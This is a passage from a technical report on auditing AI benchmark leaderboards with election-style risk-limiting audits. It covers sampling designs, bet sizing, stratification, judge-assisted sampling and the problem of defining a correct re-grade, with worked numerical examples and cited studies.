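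When errors are very rare, this method takes about as many items as the usual test. But it counts a mistake that hurt P as a reversal in P's favour. Ek and colleagues found that samples can become very large when many errors are harmless or hurt the reported winner. Most benchmarks probably have too many errors for this method to work on close pairs.

Its advantage is that it doesn't need a pair score, so in principle it could test ratings fitted to pairwise votes, which have no such score. But the margins may be too small. Huang et al. found that 0.003% of votes could decide first place on Chatbot Arena. Ruling out mismatches in that share of votes would take checking about 100,000 votes and finding no mismatches. It also isn't clear how anyone could establish the correct vote when visitors are stating a preference.

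### Polling audits

If the maintainers have published only average scores, the auditor must run a polling audit, which bets on A instead of B. The re-grades alone must then show that P leads. In a comparison audit, the re-grades only need to show that the recorded grades are accurate enough.

BRAVO is one of the older polling tests that skip ties. Stark describes it as the simplest and most widely tried method for risk-limiting audits. For P and Q, it would use only the 70 items that separate them, meaning those graded right for one model and wrong for the other. P won 40 of these, or 4/7, so the wealth would be multiplied by 8/7 when a re-grade finds only P right and by 6/7 when it finds only Q right. If the re-grades split in the same proportion, the wealth would typically take about 293 separating items to reach 20. Only 14% of items separate the two models, so this would take about 2,100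 draws.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues arrive at the same bet without discarding the ties. They set λ to twice the lead divided by the number of separating items, which is 2 × 10/70, or about 0.29. A tie has A = 1/2, so it leaves the wealth unchanged.

The number of draws a polling audit needs depends partly on the number of separating items. If P alone were right on 75 items and Q alone on 65, the gap would still be two points, but the polling audit would take about 4,200 draws. An error-free comparison audit would still take 299, because its number of draws depends only on the gap.

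BRAVO requires drawing with replacement and never revises the reported vote shares on which it bases its bets. ALPHA avoids both drawbacks. In one of Stark's simulations, a candidate reported to have 55% of the vote really had 52%. The reported winner was correct, but BRAVO needed more than 10 million ballots in at least one of 1,000 runs. ALPHA needed about 5,000 on average.

### When the grader is often wrong

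Comparison audits are efficient when most of the recorded grades are right. Suppose instead that the grader randomly gets some share of each model's outputs wrong, and that its errors help P as often as they hurt it, so that a full re-grade would again find 40 solo successes for P and 30 for Q. The number of draws needed to confirm the lead would then be roughly:

| Chance that a recorded grade is wrong | Comparison audit | Polling audit |
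|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 420 | 2,100 |
| 2% | 650 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 2,800 | 2,100 |

The polling audit ignores the recorded grades, so its figure doesn't change. At an error rate of about 7%, the comparison audit loses its advantage because its scores then vary more from item to item than the polling audit's do.

For a 5% risk limit, each of these approximate figures is the logarithm of 20 divided by the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per draw, and individual audits would vary widely around it. The figures assume that items are drawn with replacement, that the auditor knows the best bet in advance, and that errors on the two models are independent. If the grader tends to make the same mistake on both models, many errors cancel and a comparison audit needs fewer items.

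At a 5% error rate, both audits would take several times as many draws with replacement as the benchmark has items. Drawing without replacement reduces the number. Dividing the number of draws with replacement by that same number plus 500 gives a rough estimate of the share of the benchmark to re-grade, typically about three quarters for the comparison audit and four fifths for the polling audit. An auditor who doesn't know the best bet would need more, so it makes sense to plan for a full re-grade from the start.

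Several of the graders described earlier have error rates this high, including the judge model in KnowVis and, by Datacurve's estimate, SWE-bench Pro's tests. With graders this unreliable, sampling is unlikely to save much work when two models are close, though wide gaps are easier to confirm.

### How accurate ballot scanners are

Ballot scanners make far fewer errors. After the 2024 general election, Wisconsin officials hand-counted 327,230 ballots, about 10% of those cast. The Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Audit Finds No Election Machine Errors* reports an equipment error rate of 0.0%. CBS News reports that the audit found five errors, about one for every 65,000 ballots, all made by people.

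These figures partly reflect what the auditors were checking. Wolfe (2025) explains in *2024 Post-Election Voting Equipment Audit Final Report* that they were supposed to judge how a machine should read each mark, not what the voter meant, so a scanner that rejected an unclear mark as designed had made no error. A comparable check of a leaderboard would test only whether the script had applied the answer key correctly, and most scripts would pass even if the key was wrong.

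Audits that do consider unclear marks still find few discrepancies. In Pennsylvania, officials checked 55 batches of ballots from the November 2024 election and found seven discrepancies, the largest of which changed two votes. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* says such discrepancies usually come from mistakes in the hand count or from stray and unclear marks. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) gives a more cautious figure, saying that hand and machine counts miscount less than 1% of ballots unless something goes badly wrong.

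Reversals are even rarer in elections. Spertus considers a 1% rate unlikely and writes that it would generally mean something had "gone terribly wrong". On a benchmark, a bad answer key alone can cause reversals, as in the two BIRD items with a missing keyword. Election software assumes very few reversals, so copying its bet sizes may stall a leaderboard audit.

### The stopping rule

The auditor fixes the risk limit and the method for setting bets before seeing any re-grades, and then follows these steps:

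1. Re-grade a batch of items from the random sample.
2. Take the items in the order in which the random draw selected them, calculate B for each, and update the wealth.
3. If the wealth for every claim has reached 20 at some point, confirm the order and stop.
4. If not, re-grade another batch or switch to a full re-grade.
5. After a full re-grade, publish the corrected scores and the order they give, even if it is the same as before.

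Working in batches lets several people grade at once. Stark recommends making the first batch large enough to confirm the outcome if the reported results are about right. For P and Q, a first batch of 242 items would allow for bets of nine tenths of the maximum. If the wealth passes 20 partway through a batch and later falls, the confirmation still stands, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor should still publish the later errors.

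The auditor can switch to a full re-grade at any time and for any reason. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that this can't increase the risk of leaving a wrong outcome uncorrected. Stark estimates that in elections, a full count becomes cheaper once the sample reaches 5% to 15% of the ballots, because finding individual sheets of paper takes time. Opening a stored output takes almost none, so sampling can remain worthwhile for much longer on a leaderboard. Still, if an auditor has re-graded 400 of the 500 items without confirming P's lead, re-grading the last 100 will show whether P leads.

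A sample can confirm the recorded order but isn't enough to reverse it. Suppose the grader swapped P's and Q's results in P's favour on six of the first 100 items. Correcting those six moves the gap by 12 items, which more than erases P's 10-item lead, but the other 400 items may contain errors that hurt P. The maintainers should wait for the full re-grade before moving Q above P.

Failing to confirm an order doesn't show that it is wrong. If the auditor re-grades 200 items and finds no errors, the wealth at the largest bet is only about 13, so P's lead remains unconfirmed. If the budget runs out then, the maintainers can report that the auditor found no errors in 200 items, but they can't say the order passed a risk-limiting audit with a 5% limit.

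Readers should be able to check the decision. The Colorado Secretary of State publishes a list of discrepancies showing the machine's record, the audit board's reading, whether the board's two members agreed, and the most likely cause. A leaderboard's auditor could publish the same details for each disputed grade, along with the bets and the wealth after each item, so that anyone could recalculate the result.

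## Reducing the number of outputs to re-grade

If an auditor gives every item the same chance of selection, confirming P's two-point lead takes 299 error-free draws. That figure assumes that any item's grades could be completely reversed in P's favour. Most items can't contain such an error, and the auditor can tell which ones could from the recorded grades, before re-grading. The auditor can then concentrate on the items where errors could have inflated P's lead the most. A judge model can also help to choose items or supply provisional grades for the rest, but some of these methods have weaker guarantees.

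### How much error an item can hide

The pair score A can't fall below 0, so the overstatement on an item can't exceed its recorded pair score. If the grader marked only P right, the recorded score is 1 and a re-grade could lower it to 0. If the grader marked only Q right, the recorded score is already 0, so any error on that item must have favored Q.

| Recorded grades | Items | Largest overstatement per item | Total |
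|---|---|---|---|
| Only P right | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Same grade for both | 430 | 1/2 | 215 |
| Only Q right | 30 | 0 | 0 |

All 500 items together can hide an overstatement of at most 255, and it takes 5 to erase P's lead.

The auditor now draws items with replacement, with probabilities proportional to these bounds. Each of P's 40 solo successes has a 1 in 255 chance of being picked on each draw, and each tied item has a 1 in 510 chance. After re-grading an item, the auditor divides the overstatement by that item's bound. If P doesn't lead, these fractions average at least 5/255 over many draws. At the largest bet, an error-free draw therefore multiplies the wealth by 255/250, or 1.02, so 152 such draws raise it above 20.

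Some draws select an item that was already drawn, and the auditor doesn't need to re-grade it again. The 152 draws would cover about 129 different items on average, compared with the 225 an auditor needs when drawing with equal chances and without replacement.

This method comes from accounting. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) describe it in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* as common in financial audits, where an account's reported dollar value is the upper limit on its error. They point out that errors in both accounts and vote counts are usually zero or small but occasionally large, so an auditor needs to know the largest possible error as well as the typical one.

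If the audit tests several pairs of models, each item has a different bound for each pair. An error worth one item is a tenth of P's lead over Q but a fiftieth of P's lead over a model that trails by 50 items. Hall and colleagues describe a solution from election audits that expresses each possible error as a share of the lead it could reduce and uses the largest share across all pairs.

### Items on which the models gave the same answer

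Suppose the benchmark is multiple choice. P and Q then chose the same letter on the 300 items marked right for both. Suppose they also chose the same wrong letter on 80 of the 130 items marked wrong for both. Correcting the key on any of these 380 items can't change the gap, so their bound is 0. The bounds on the other 50 tied items add up to 25, so the total falls from 255 to 65. Each error-free draw now multiplies the wealth by 65/60, and 38 such draws are enough. They would cover about 31 different items.

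A simpler design achieves most of this saving. The auditor sets aside the 380 items and samples uniformly at random, without replacement, from the other 120. This requires re-grading 54 items if there are no errors.

Knowing the direction of possible errors also reduces the number of outputs to re-grade. If re-grades could only turn a pass into a fail, as in Panda's EvalPlus experiment, each item that P passed could contribute an error of at most 1/2, and every other item could contribute none. These maximum errors would total 170, and 101 error-free draws would confirm the lead.

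These calculations rely on bounds that are certain to hold. The 38-draw figure requires that identical answers always get identical re-grades, which can fail in several ways:

- A script may have extracted the letters from longer responses and misread one of them. The auditor should compare the responses themselves, or check the extraction separately.
- Two people may grade the same answer differently. One person should grade it once, and the auditor should apply that grade to both models.
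- Free-text answers are rarely identical. Software may classify two essays as equivalent, but that is a prediction, and a re-grader might accept only one of them.
- Two agents may end with the same message after doing different things, such as booking different hotel rooms. Their final environments must match as well.

For essays and most agent runs, the auditor should therefore go back to the total of 255.

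Hall and colleagues describe a New Jersey statute that let auditors assume that no more than 20% of the votes in any district had gone to the wrong candidate. Under that assumption, an error big enough to change the winner has to be spread over many districts, so a modest sample will probably include some of it. If one district had a much larger error, the audit's real risk could be higher than its stated limit. The same could happen when an auditor assumes that similar essays will get the same re-grade and some of them don't.

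### What errors do to the saving

A single wrong grade can add more draws to the audit when the auditor samples by bounds. If P and Q were both marked right and the re-grade finds P wrong, the overstatement is 1/2, the maximum for that item. At the largest bet, the gambler would then lose all their wealth. At nine tenths of the largest bet, the audit needs 168 draws with no errors and 298 with one such error, which is still fewer than the 398 draws an equal-chance audit needs after one wrong grade.

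Sampling by bounds loses its advantage when grading errors are frequent. If the grader randomly gets 1% of each model's outputs wrong, sampling by bounds takes about 430 draws, compared with about 420 when every item has an equal chance of being drawn. Random mistakes are as common on tied items as on P's solo successes, so drawing the solo successes more often gains little. Setting aside items with identical answers still helps, because errors on those items cancel. Under the same assumptions, an audit that does this would take about 50 draws.

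### Benchmarks with more than one grader

Suppose unit tests graded 400 of the 500 items and a judge model graded the other 100. The auditor may want to sample the two groups, or strata, separately, perhaps because different experts must re-grade them or because only one group has item-level records.

Errors in the two strata add up, so P's lead disappears if together they overstate it by a net 5. All 5 could come from the judge, 2 could come from the judge and 3 from the tests, or the judge's errors could overstate the lead by 6 while the tests' errors understate it by 1. The auditor has to find strong evidence against every such split.

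*Sweeter than SUITE* (Spertus and Stark, 2022) combines evidence across strata using one series of bets per stratum. For each possible split of the error across strata, the auditor bets in each stratum that the error there is smaller than the split requires. The auditor then multiplies the wealth from each stratum's bets and confirms the claim when the product reaches 20 even for the least favourable split. The product can combine polling in one stratum with comparison in the other.

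They tested the method on a 2018 pilot in Kalamazoo, Michigan, where officials had sampled 8 ballots from a stratum with individual machine records and 32 from one without them. The original analysis gave a measured risk (the reciprocal of the wealth) of 3.7%. Multiplying the bets reduced it to 0.3% with the same 40 ballots.

The auditor can also use the results so far to decide which stratum to draw from next. In simulated audits with two strata of 1,000 ballots, Spertus and Stark stopped drawing from a stratum once its results suggested it would add little evidence. This always reduced the average sample size compared with drawing from both strata in proportion to their size. A bad rule for choosing strata can make the sample much larger, but it doesn't increase the risk of confirming a false claim.

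If the judge is very unreliable, the auditor can re-grade all 100 items it graded and sample only the rest. If those 100 contain no net error, confirming the lead takes another 180 error-free items from the rest, for a total of 280. This is more than the 225 an ordinary sample needs when it contains no errors, but it removes doubt about the items most likely to be wrong.

### When only group totals survive

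Stark (2023), in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, shows that a comparison audit can use totals instead of the recorded grade for every item, with a method called ONEAudit.

Suppose the maintainers have kept only each model's total for each subject. In a subject with 100 items, P got 80 right and Q got 72, so the average pair score is 0.54. The auditor enters 0.54 as the recorded score of every item and runs a normal comparison audit. The overstatement for an item is −0.46 if re-grading shows that only P was right, 0.54 if only Q was right, and 0.04 if they tied. These overstatements are wrong for individual items, but their total is correct because the entered scores have the same sum as the real ones, so the risk limit still holds.

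The number of draws needed depends on how similar the items in each group are. Stark gives an example with 20,000 ballots, a five-point margin and individual records for only half of the ballots. With precinct totals for the rest, the audit takes about 800 ballots if each precinct splits 90 to 10, and 170 if each splits 99 to 1. A polling audit would take 2,300 ballots, and an audit with individual records for every ballot would take 125.

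Georgia used totals in the older way when it audited its 2022 contest for Secretary of State. Officials hand-counted whole batches of ballots and compared each batch with its reported total, examining more than 231,000 ballots. Stark estimates that an efficient audit of that kind would have needed about 103,300 ballots, ONEAudit about 1,380 and simple polling about 700. Polling needed fewer ballots than ONEAudit because the test used for ONEAudit was inefficient. Stark expects that with another test, ONEAudit would need no more ballots than polling.

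Subject totals would help much less on a typical leaderboard, because most items in any subject are ties and each model wins some of the rest. If P led Q by 12 points on half the benchmark and trailed by 8 on the other half, using the two subtotals would reduce the polling audit's 2,100 draws by only about 7%.

ONEAudit is more useful when only some of the records are missing. If the maintainers have accurate item-level grades for 400 items and only totals for the other 100, with the same proportions of wins and ties in both groups, confirming P's lead takes about 490 draws with replacement.

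### Letting a judge model steer the sample

A second judge model could read every stored output and estimate how likely each recorded grade is to be wrong. The auditor could then sample the suspicious items more often. To keep the sample fair, the auditor adjusts each overstatement for the item's chance of selection:

counted overstatement = overstatement found × (equal chance / chance actually used)

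An error on an item with three times the usual chance of selection counts a third as much. On average, this weighting cancels the effect of uneven selection, no matter how bad the judge's estimates are. The auditor must set the chances before each draw and give every item that could contain an overstatement some chance of selection. Otherwise, the judge's estimates could steer the audit away from the errors the judge missed.

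*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for company accounts. An AI system scores each transaction for likely misstatement, and the auditor draws a random sample for a person to check. Ideally, a transaction's chance of selection would be proportional to the amount misstated, but nobody knows that amount in advance. If the scores are certain to be within a known factor of the truth, the method multiplies each score by the transaction's value to set its chance of selection.

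When the accuracy of the scores is unknown, they set each transaction's chance of being sampled by its value alone. They then compare the score of each sampled transaction with the average score expected from that draw. If high scores have tended to accompany large errors, they use the difference to cancel some of the random variation from sampling. The size of this adjustment depends on how well earlier scores matched the errors found, so useless scores come to have little effect. In their simulations, good scores substantially reduced the number of checks.

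The method's guarantee is exact for a fixed list sampled without replacement, and the auditor can check after every draw. The method produces a range for the total misstatement. A leaderboard auditor could use a similar range for the total overstatement and confirm P's lead once the whole range was below 5.

Drawing suspicious items more often doesn't always reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose a judge marks 75 of the 500 items as suspicious, and the auditor is about four times as likely to draw each of them as any other item. If the grader is wrong on 5% of outputs and the suspicious items contain 90% of its errors, the number of draws falls from about 1,500 to about 750. But if the grader made no errors, the number rises from 299 to 427, because an error on a rarely drawn item would count for more than usual and the auditor must make smaller bets in case one turns up.

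*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* describes a method for learning which items are most useful for humans to check. The method gives every item the same chance of a human check until it has at least 30 human labels. It then estimates how unpredictable the human label is for each new item, given everything the judges reported, and sets the item's chance of a human check in proportion to that estimate. The chance never falls below a fixed minimum, so any item can still be checked.

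When used to estimate how often a judge model agreed with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce a range 10 percentage points wide, while the best existing method needed about 1,100. In simulations, the learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than giving every item an equal chance of being checked. Checking items on which the judges were unsure was no better than equal chances, and checking items on which they disagreed was markedly worse. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a judge's confidence is a good guide to where human checks are needed.

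This guarantee is also exact no matter when the auditor stops, provided that the items are drawn independently and the human labels contain no errors. On a fixed benchmark, an auditor can make the draws independent by sampling with replacement, as in the Chatbot Arena experiments.

### Correcting a judge's scores with a few human grades

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge model to grade everything and a few human grades to correct the result. In its simplest form:

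corrected score = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Suppose the judge gives model P a score of 70% on the whole benchmark. On a random sample of 50 outputs, people give P 66% and the judge gives it 72%. The correction is 66 − 72 = −6 points, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 70 − 6 = 64%. Newer versions of this method multiply the judge's grades by a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the judge is poor.

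Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this on product search. Adding an LLM judge's grades for 60,000 queries to human grades for 30 reduced the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, from 4.45 to 3.50. About 48 human-graded queries alone would give the same standard error. Using 3,000 judged queries worked almost as well as using 60,000, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the small human sample.

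Divekar also ranked three versions of a working search system with 100 human labels and 8,400 from a judge. A live test with customers confirmed the order. Without the correction, the judge's scores couldn't separate the versions. Three versions can be ordered in six ways, so getting the order right once is weak evidence that the method ranks systems reliably, but the example shows how little human grading it can need.

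Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to sites like Chatbot Arena in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Their method, PP-Rank, corrects for the fact that such sites compare some pairs of models more often than others. They tested it on real answers from ten models, with a reward model simulating the human votes. After 10,000 votes, human feedback alone was enough to correctly certify the best model in 38% of trials when all pairs appeared equally often. Concentrating votes on the contenders for first place raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

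The correction for unequal selection is essential. When the site mostly compared leading models, a standard prediction-powered method produced ranges meant to contain the true difference between two models 90% of the time, but for the pair where the method did worst, they almost never did. Sargent and colleagues also prove that when human preferences are noisy, a site that stops asking people about a pair of models loses precision, even if it has a good judge.

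PP-Rank's guarantee is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows, and it holds only if the stopping point is chosen in advance. In tests, its 90% ranges had a success rate of 87% to 88% for the pair with the lowest rate, even after 10,000 votes. Divekar's estimate is unbiased at any sample size, meaning that its errors average out over many samples, but this alone doesn't limit the chance of confirming a wrong order in any one audit. An auditor who has promised a 5% risk limit and has only a few dozen re-grades would be better off using one of the betting methods, whose limits are exact at any sample size.

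*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when several judges are available, it is usually better to keep them all and use human labels to correct their combined output than to use the labels to discard the weaker judges.

### One grade each for many items

People make mistakes too, so the auditor must decide whether to have several people grade each output. Suppose the budget allows *B* gradings, with *k* people grading each item. The random error in an estimated average then has a variance of:

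(*k* × variance between items + variance between graders) / *B*

This is smallest when *k* is 1, because a second grade for the same item reduces only grader noise, whereas grading a new item also reduces the uncertainty about unchecked items.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a similar result for ranking models, a proof that it is best to collect one noisy label per item when annotators are unreliable. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared spreading a fixed budget across items with concentrating it on fewer items, using datasets in which several people had labelled the emotions in conversations. Spreading the budget did better in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The paper warns that this isn't a universal rule.

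The auditor should use the same items for both models, however those items are chosen. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out that comparing models on different items confuses differences in ability with differences in item difficulty. In a polling audit of P and Q, using separate items would take about three times as many gradings per model. Sharing items also saves reading time. The paper cites earlier work showing that the effort of human evaluation depends mainly on the item and hardly at all on the output.

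Accurate re-grading is even more important in a comparison audit, because each mistake by a re-grader looks like an error in the recorded grades. If the recorded grades are perfect but re-graders randomly misjudge 2% of outputs, confirming P's lead takes about 650 draws instead of 299. Taking the majority grade of three independent re-graders would reduce this to about 310 draws, but each draw would need three gradings, for a total of about 930 per model, compared with 650 for a single re-grader. Using two re-graders, and a third only when they disagree, would take about 630 gradings per model, nearly the same as a single re-grader.

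The case for grading each output once depends on mistakes being random and not favouring either model. It is also weaker when the correct grade is a matter of opinion, such as whether a comment is toxic. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item such comparisons need. Accounting for the habits each rater brings to every item raised the best number from 9 to 20 on one toxicity dataset, and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations.

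## Deciding what counts as the correct grade

Every calculation so far has treated the re-grade as correct. Election officials can treat a recount as correct because the law sets out how to read a voter's mark, and a full recount settles the result. Nothing comparable exists for an essay, a proof or the log of an agent's work, and two experts can disagree about the same output. The auditor therefore has to decide before the audit whose grade will count.

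### What a recount settles

Election researchers usually treat the recount's result as correct. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) assumes that a full manual tabulation finds the correct outcome. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) describes a full hand count that "reveals the correct outcome" and overrides the machines' result.

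People make mistakes when they count votes by hand. Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) reports error rates of up to 2%. The Conversation puts the rate at 2% when people sorted ballots into stacks and at 0.5% to 1% when they read each vote and marked it on a tally. Inside Science notes that ambiguous marks did not cause these errors.

In *Learning from Recounts*, Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues compared original counts with recounts in two statewide Wisconsin elections. For candidates printed on the ballot, the two counts differed by just under 0.2% of votes in each election. For registered write-in candidates, the 2016 totals were off by about 27%. Wisconsin counts a write-in even if the voter left the oval beside it blank, so a scanner can miss it. The recount was also imperfect. Fifteen of the 72 counties reported no votes for unregistered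 write-in candidates in either count, probably because some of them never counted these votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues still treat the recount as the truth, but concede that a perfectly correct count may not exist.

Some ballot marks are also hard to read. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) uses an estimate that about 0.5% of ballots carry an ambiguous mark. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Florida's Senate Recount Won't Be Easy*, the political scientist Barry Burden says that scanners are consistent but poor at working out what a voter meant, so people have to decide.

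Only about one election ballot in 200 is ambiguous, and officials have legal authority to decide how to count it. Experts disagree about a far larger share of outputs on difficult benchmarks, and nobody has the authority to settle the correct grade.

Stark describes an election problem closer to the one on leaderboards. Some voters choose candidates on a screen, and a machine prints their ballot. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, an audit of the paper ballots can't detect the error. The audit limits the risk of a wrong outcome only if "correct outcome" means the outcome an accurate tally of the paper ballots would show.

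A re-grading audit needs a similar definition of the correct grade. It can certify that P would outscore Q if the auditor applied the stated re-grading procedure to every stored output on these 500 items. The risk limit applies only to that claim. The auditor can't tell from the sample whether the procedure gives the right grades.

### How often experts agree

Agreement depends heavily on what experts have to judge. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to check 18 AI-written solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error. They named the same first faulty step only 43% of the time.

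Clear guidelines can produce similar agreement on less definite questions. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), annotators judged whether a written research idea was specific enough to implement and agreed on 92% of real examples and 96% of synthetic ones. Agreement is harder to reach on partial credit. When three people scored the same ten answers to business cases in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 47% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

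Even 93% agreement between two re-graders is low when the models are close. If the re-graders make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each misgrades about 3.6% of outputs. If one of them re-graded every output and P's true lead over Q were 10 items, random mistakes would put Q level with P or ahead about 7% of the time, which is more than a typical risk limit.

### Choosing a re-grading procedure

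A single expert is the cheapest human option. A strict expert will be strict with both models, which is probably why rankings in text retrieval mostly stayed the same when the assessor changed. But the auditor can't tell from one expert's grades how many of them another expert would dispute. The auditor could estimate this by having a second expert grade a random part of the sample.

A panel resolves some of those disputes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts scored 48 solutions from 0 to 7 against the official marking scheme, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each solution. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts labeling data in any field also grade independently first, then discuss only the cases that need it. Starting with discussion would let one confident expert sway the others.

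*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a panel that takes less work. A second expert graded just over 40% of the solutions, and the two experts discussed a grade only if they differed by more than one mark out of seven. That tolerance may be too loose for an audit. On a 500-item benchmark graded this way, a lead of two percentage points is 70 marks out of 3,500, so one-mark differences on 70 outputs could erase it if they all went in the same direction.

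If the panel can't agree, a third expert can read both explanations and decide, as in the protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026). The third expert must also work without knowing which model produced the output or what grade was recorded for it. Seeking a third opinion only when a re-grade contradicts the recorded grade would make the audit more likely to confirm a wrong order, because only evidence against the leaderboard would get extra scrutiny.

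A stronger AI model is cheaper than human graders and can grade far more outputs. If the auditor can afford to have it grade all 1,000 outputs from P and Q, there is no need for a sample. On the ten business answers, an automated grader's scores were within ten points of the human score 40% of the time, while two people's scores were that close to each other 47% of the time, though ten answers are too few to establish much.

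The greater danger is that a model re-grader will defer to a wrong answer key. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models faulty physics solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The models reported errors in these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer. They reported errors in sound solutions 58 percentage points more often with a wrong key than with the right one.

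Withholding the key avoids this problem but makes the task harder. Eight models asked to find any error in a solution's reasoning without the key had an average balanced accuracy of 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model flags faulty solutions and how often it passes sound ones. Finding any error in the reasoning is harder than checking a final answer.

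For code and some agent tasks, the auditor can run the stored program against better tests or inspect the saved final state. The same output then gets the same grade every time, however persuasively the model writes. But someone has to decide what the tests check, and a stricter test can reject a correct solution that this person didn't foresee. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* therefore compares automated replays of an agent's actions with experts' inspection of the result.

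All of these procedures work better with a written rubric that the auditor fixes before drawing the sample. Otherwise the standard may drift as re-graders see more outputs. A trial run helps find gaps in the rubric. In the physics study, the largest source of disagreement during the trial was how to treat exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues then decided to count false claims made along the way as errors, but not approaches that were tried and dropped.

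For open-ended outputs from closely ranked models, the best choice is probably a tested rubric, two experts who grade independently, and a third who settles their disagreements. For short answers that an expert can verify by calculation, one expert may be enough.

### Relabelling ImageNet

A rubric can fail even after careful preparation. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which several earlier teams had already corrected in whole or in part. Their guidelines were unreliable, although they had studied the dataset's problems beforehand and expected that to be enough.

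Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. Some annotators zoomed in and found objects only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that a viewer notices immediately. Other questions came up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a reflection in a mirror counts. The team revised the guidelines repeatedly and then began a second pass over images they had already labelled.

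They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, close to the 11.1% in Guo's separate relabelling. Estimates of how many images have more than one valid label vary much more. Four earlier estimates ranged from 11% to 22%, and the new one is 33%, partly because of the original instruction to label everything.

The new labels reversed the order of four of the 45 pairs among the ten models tested. With the old labels, EfficientNetV2, a conventional image classifier, scored 87.1%, and SigLIP2-g, which learned from images paired with text, scored 86.7%. With the new labels, EfficientNetV2 scores 88.2% and SigLIP2-g scores 89.0%. Some of the change comes from correcting mistakes and some from a different rule, because any of several valid answers now counts as correct.

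A leaderboard auditor can't wait for a final set of labels, since there may never be one. The audit result should therefore name the exact version of the rubric it used. If the maintainers later change the rubric, the result still applies, but only to the old version.

### How re-graders' mistakes affect the guarantee

If re-graders make random mistakes at the same rates for both models, the main effect is extra work. In the earlier calculation, a 2% error rate raises the number of draws needed to confirm P's lead from 299 to about 650.

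The 5% risk limit can even apply to the true order in this case, provided the auditor samples with replacement and gets a fresh, independent grade on every draw. By the formula for judge errors, the re-grades will not favour P on average unless P truly leads, so bets on a false claim still can't grow on average. A single full re-grade doesn't have this protection, because if P and Q are truly level, random mistakes alone will put P ahead almost half the time.

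Mistakes that favour one model are more serious. Suppose Q truly leads by 5 items and P has 170 wrong outputs. If the re-graders pass 5% of P's wrong outputs and make no other mistakes, P gains 8 or 9 items and appears to lead. A larger sample would not remove this bias, and it would make the auditor more confident in the wrong order.

Mistakes that re-graders share with the original grader are hard to detect because they look like agreement. Suppose 11 of P's 40 solo successes are wrong, so Q really leads 30 to 29. If the re-graders use the same faulty answer key, they will repeat all 11 mistakes, find no errors and confirm P's lead after 225 items. Even if they catch nine of the 11, P will lead the full re-grade 31 to 30.

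Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, encountered this limitation in a real re-grade. Their benchmark has 37 physics tasks in which agents operate simulated laboratory instruments. An AI model reviews the code and sequence of actions from each run, then a second call to the same model uses that review to score the run from 0 to 4 against a rubric. Ten agent configurations produced 1,850 runs.

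The researchers had a newer model repeat the scoring on 207 runs. It gave the same score to 163 of them (79%), a higher score to 38 and a lower score to six. Its scores were 0.16 points higher on average, which would not affect the ranking if the increase were the same for every agent. The top two and bottom two agents kept those positions, and no agent in the middle moved more than one place.

However, both scoring models read the same first-stage review, so if it overlooked a faulty measurement, both could score the run too high. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect such a bias, and that they have not yet compared the scores with human grades on a large scale. Their re-grade therefore tests only the scoring stage. It also can't establish which of the top two agents is better. The two were 0.03 points apart, and with about 21 re-graded runs per agent, changing one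 score by one point moves an agent's average by about 0.05.

An auditor can reduce shared mistakes by having re-graders work out an answer before they see the key. Comparing models' answers with the key can also reveal errors in it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes checking every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right according to the key. This check found two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam. But it misses a wrong key that two or more models match, and such a key can affect the ranking if other models gave the correct answer.

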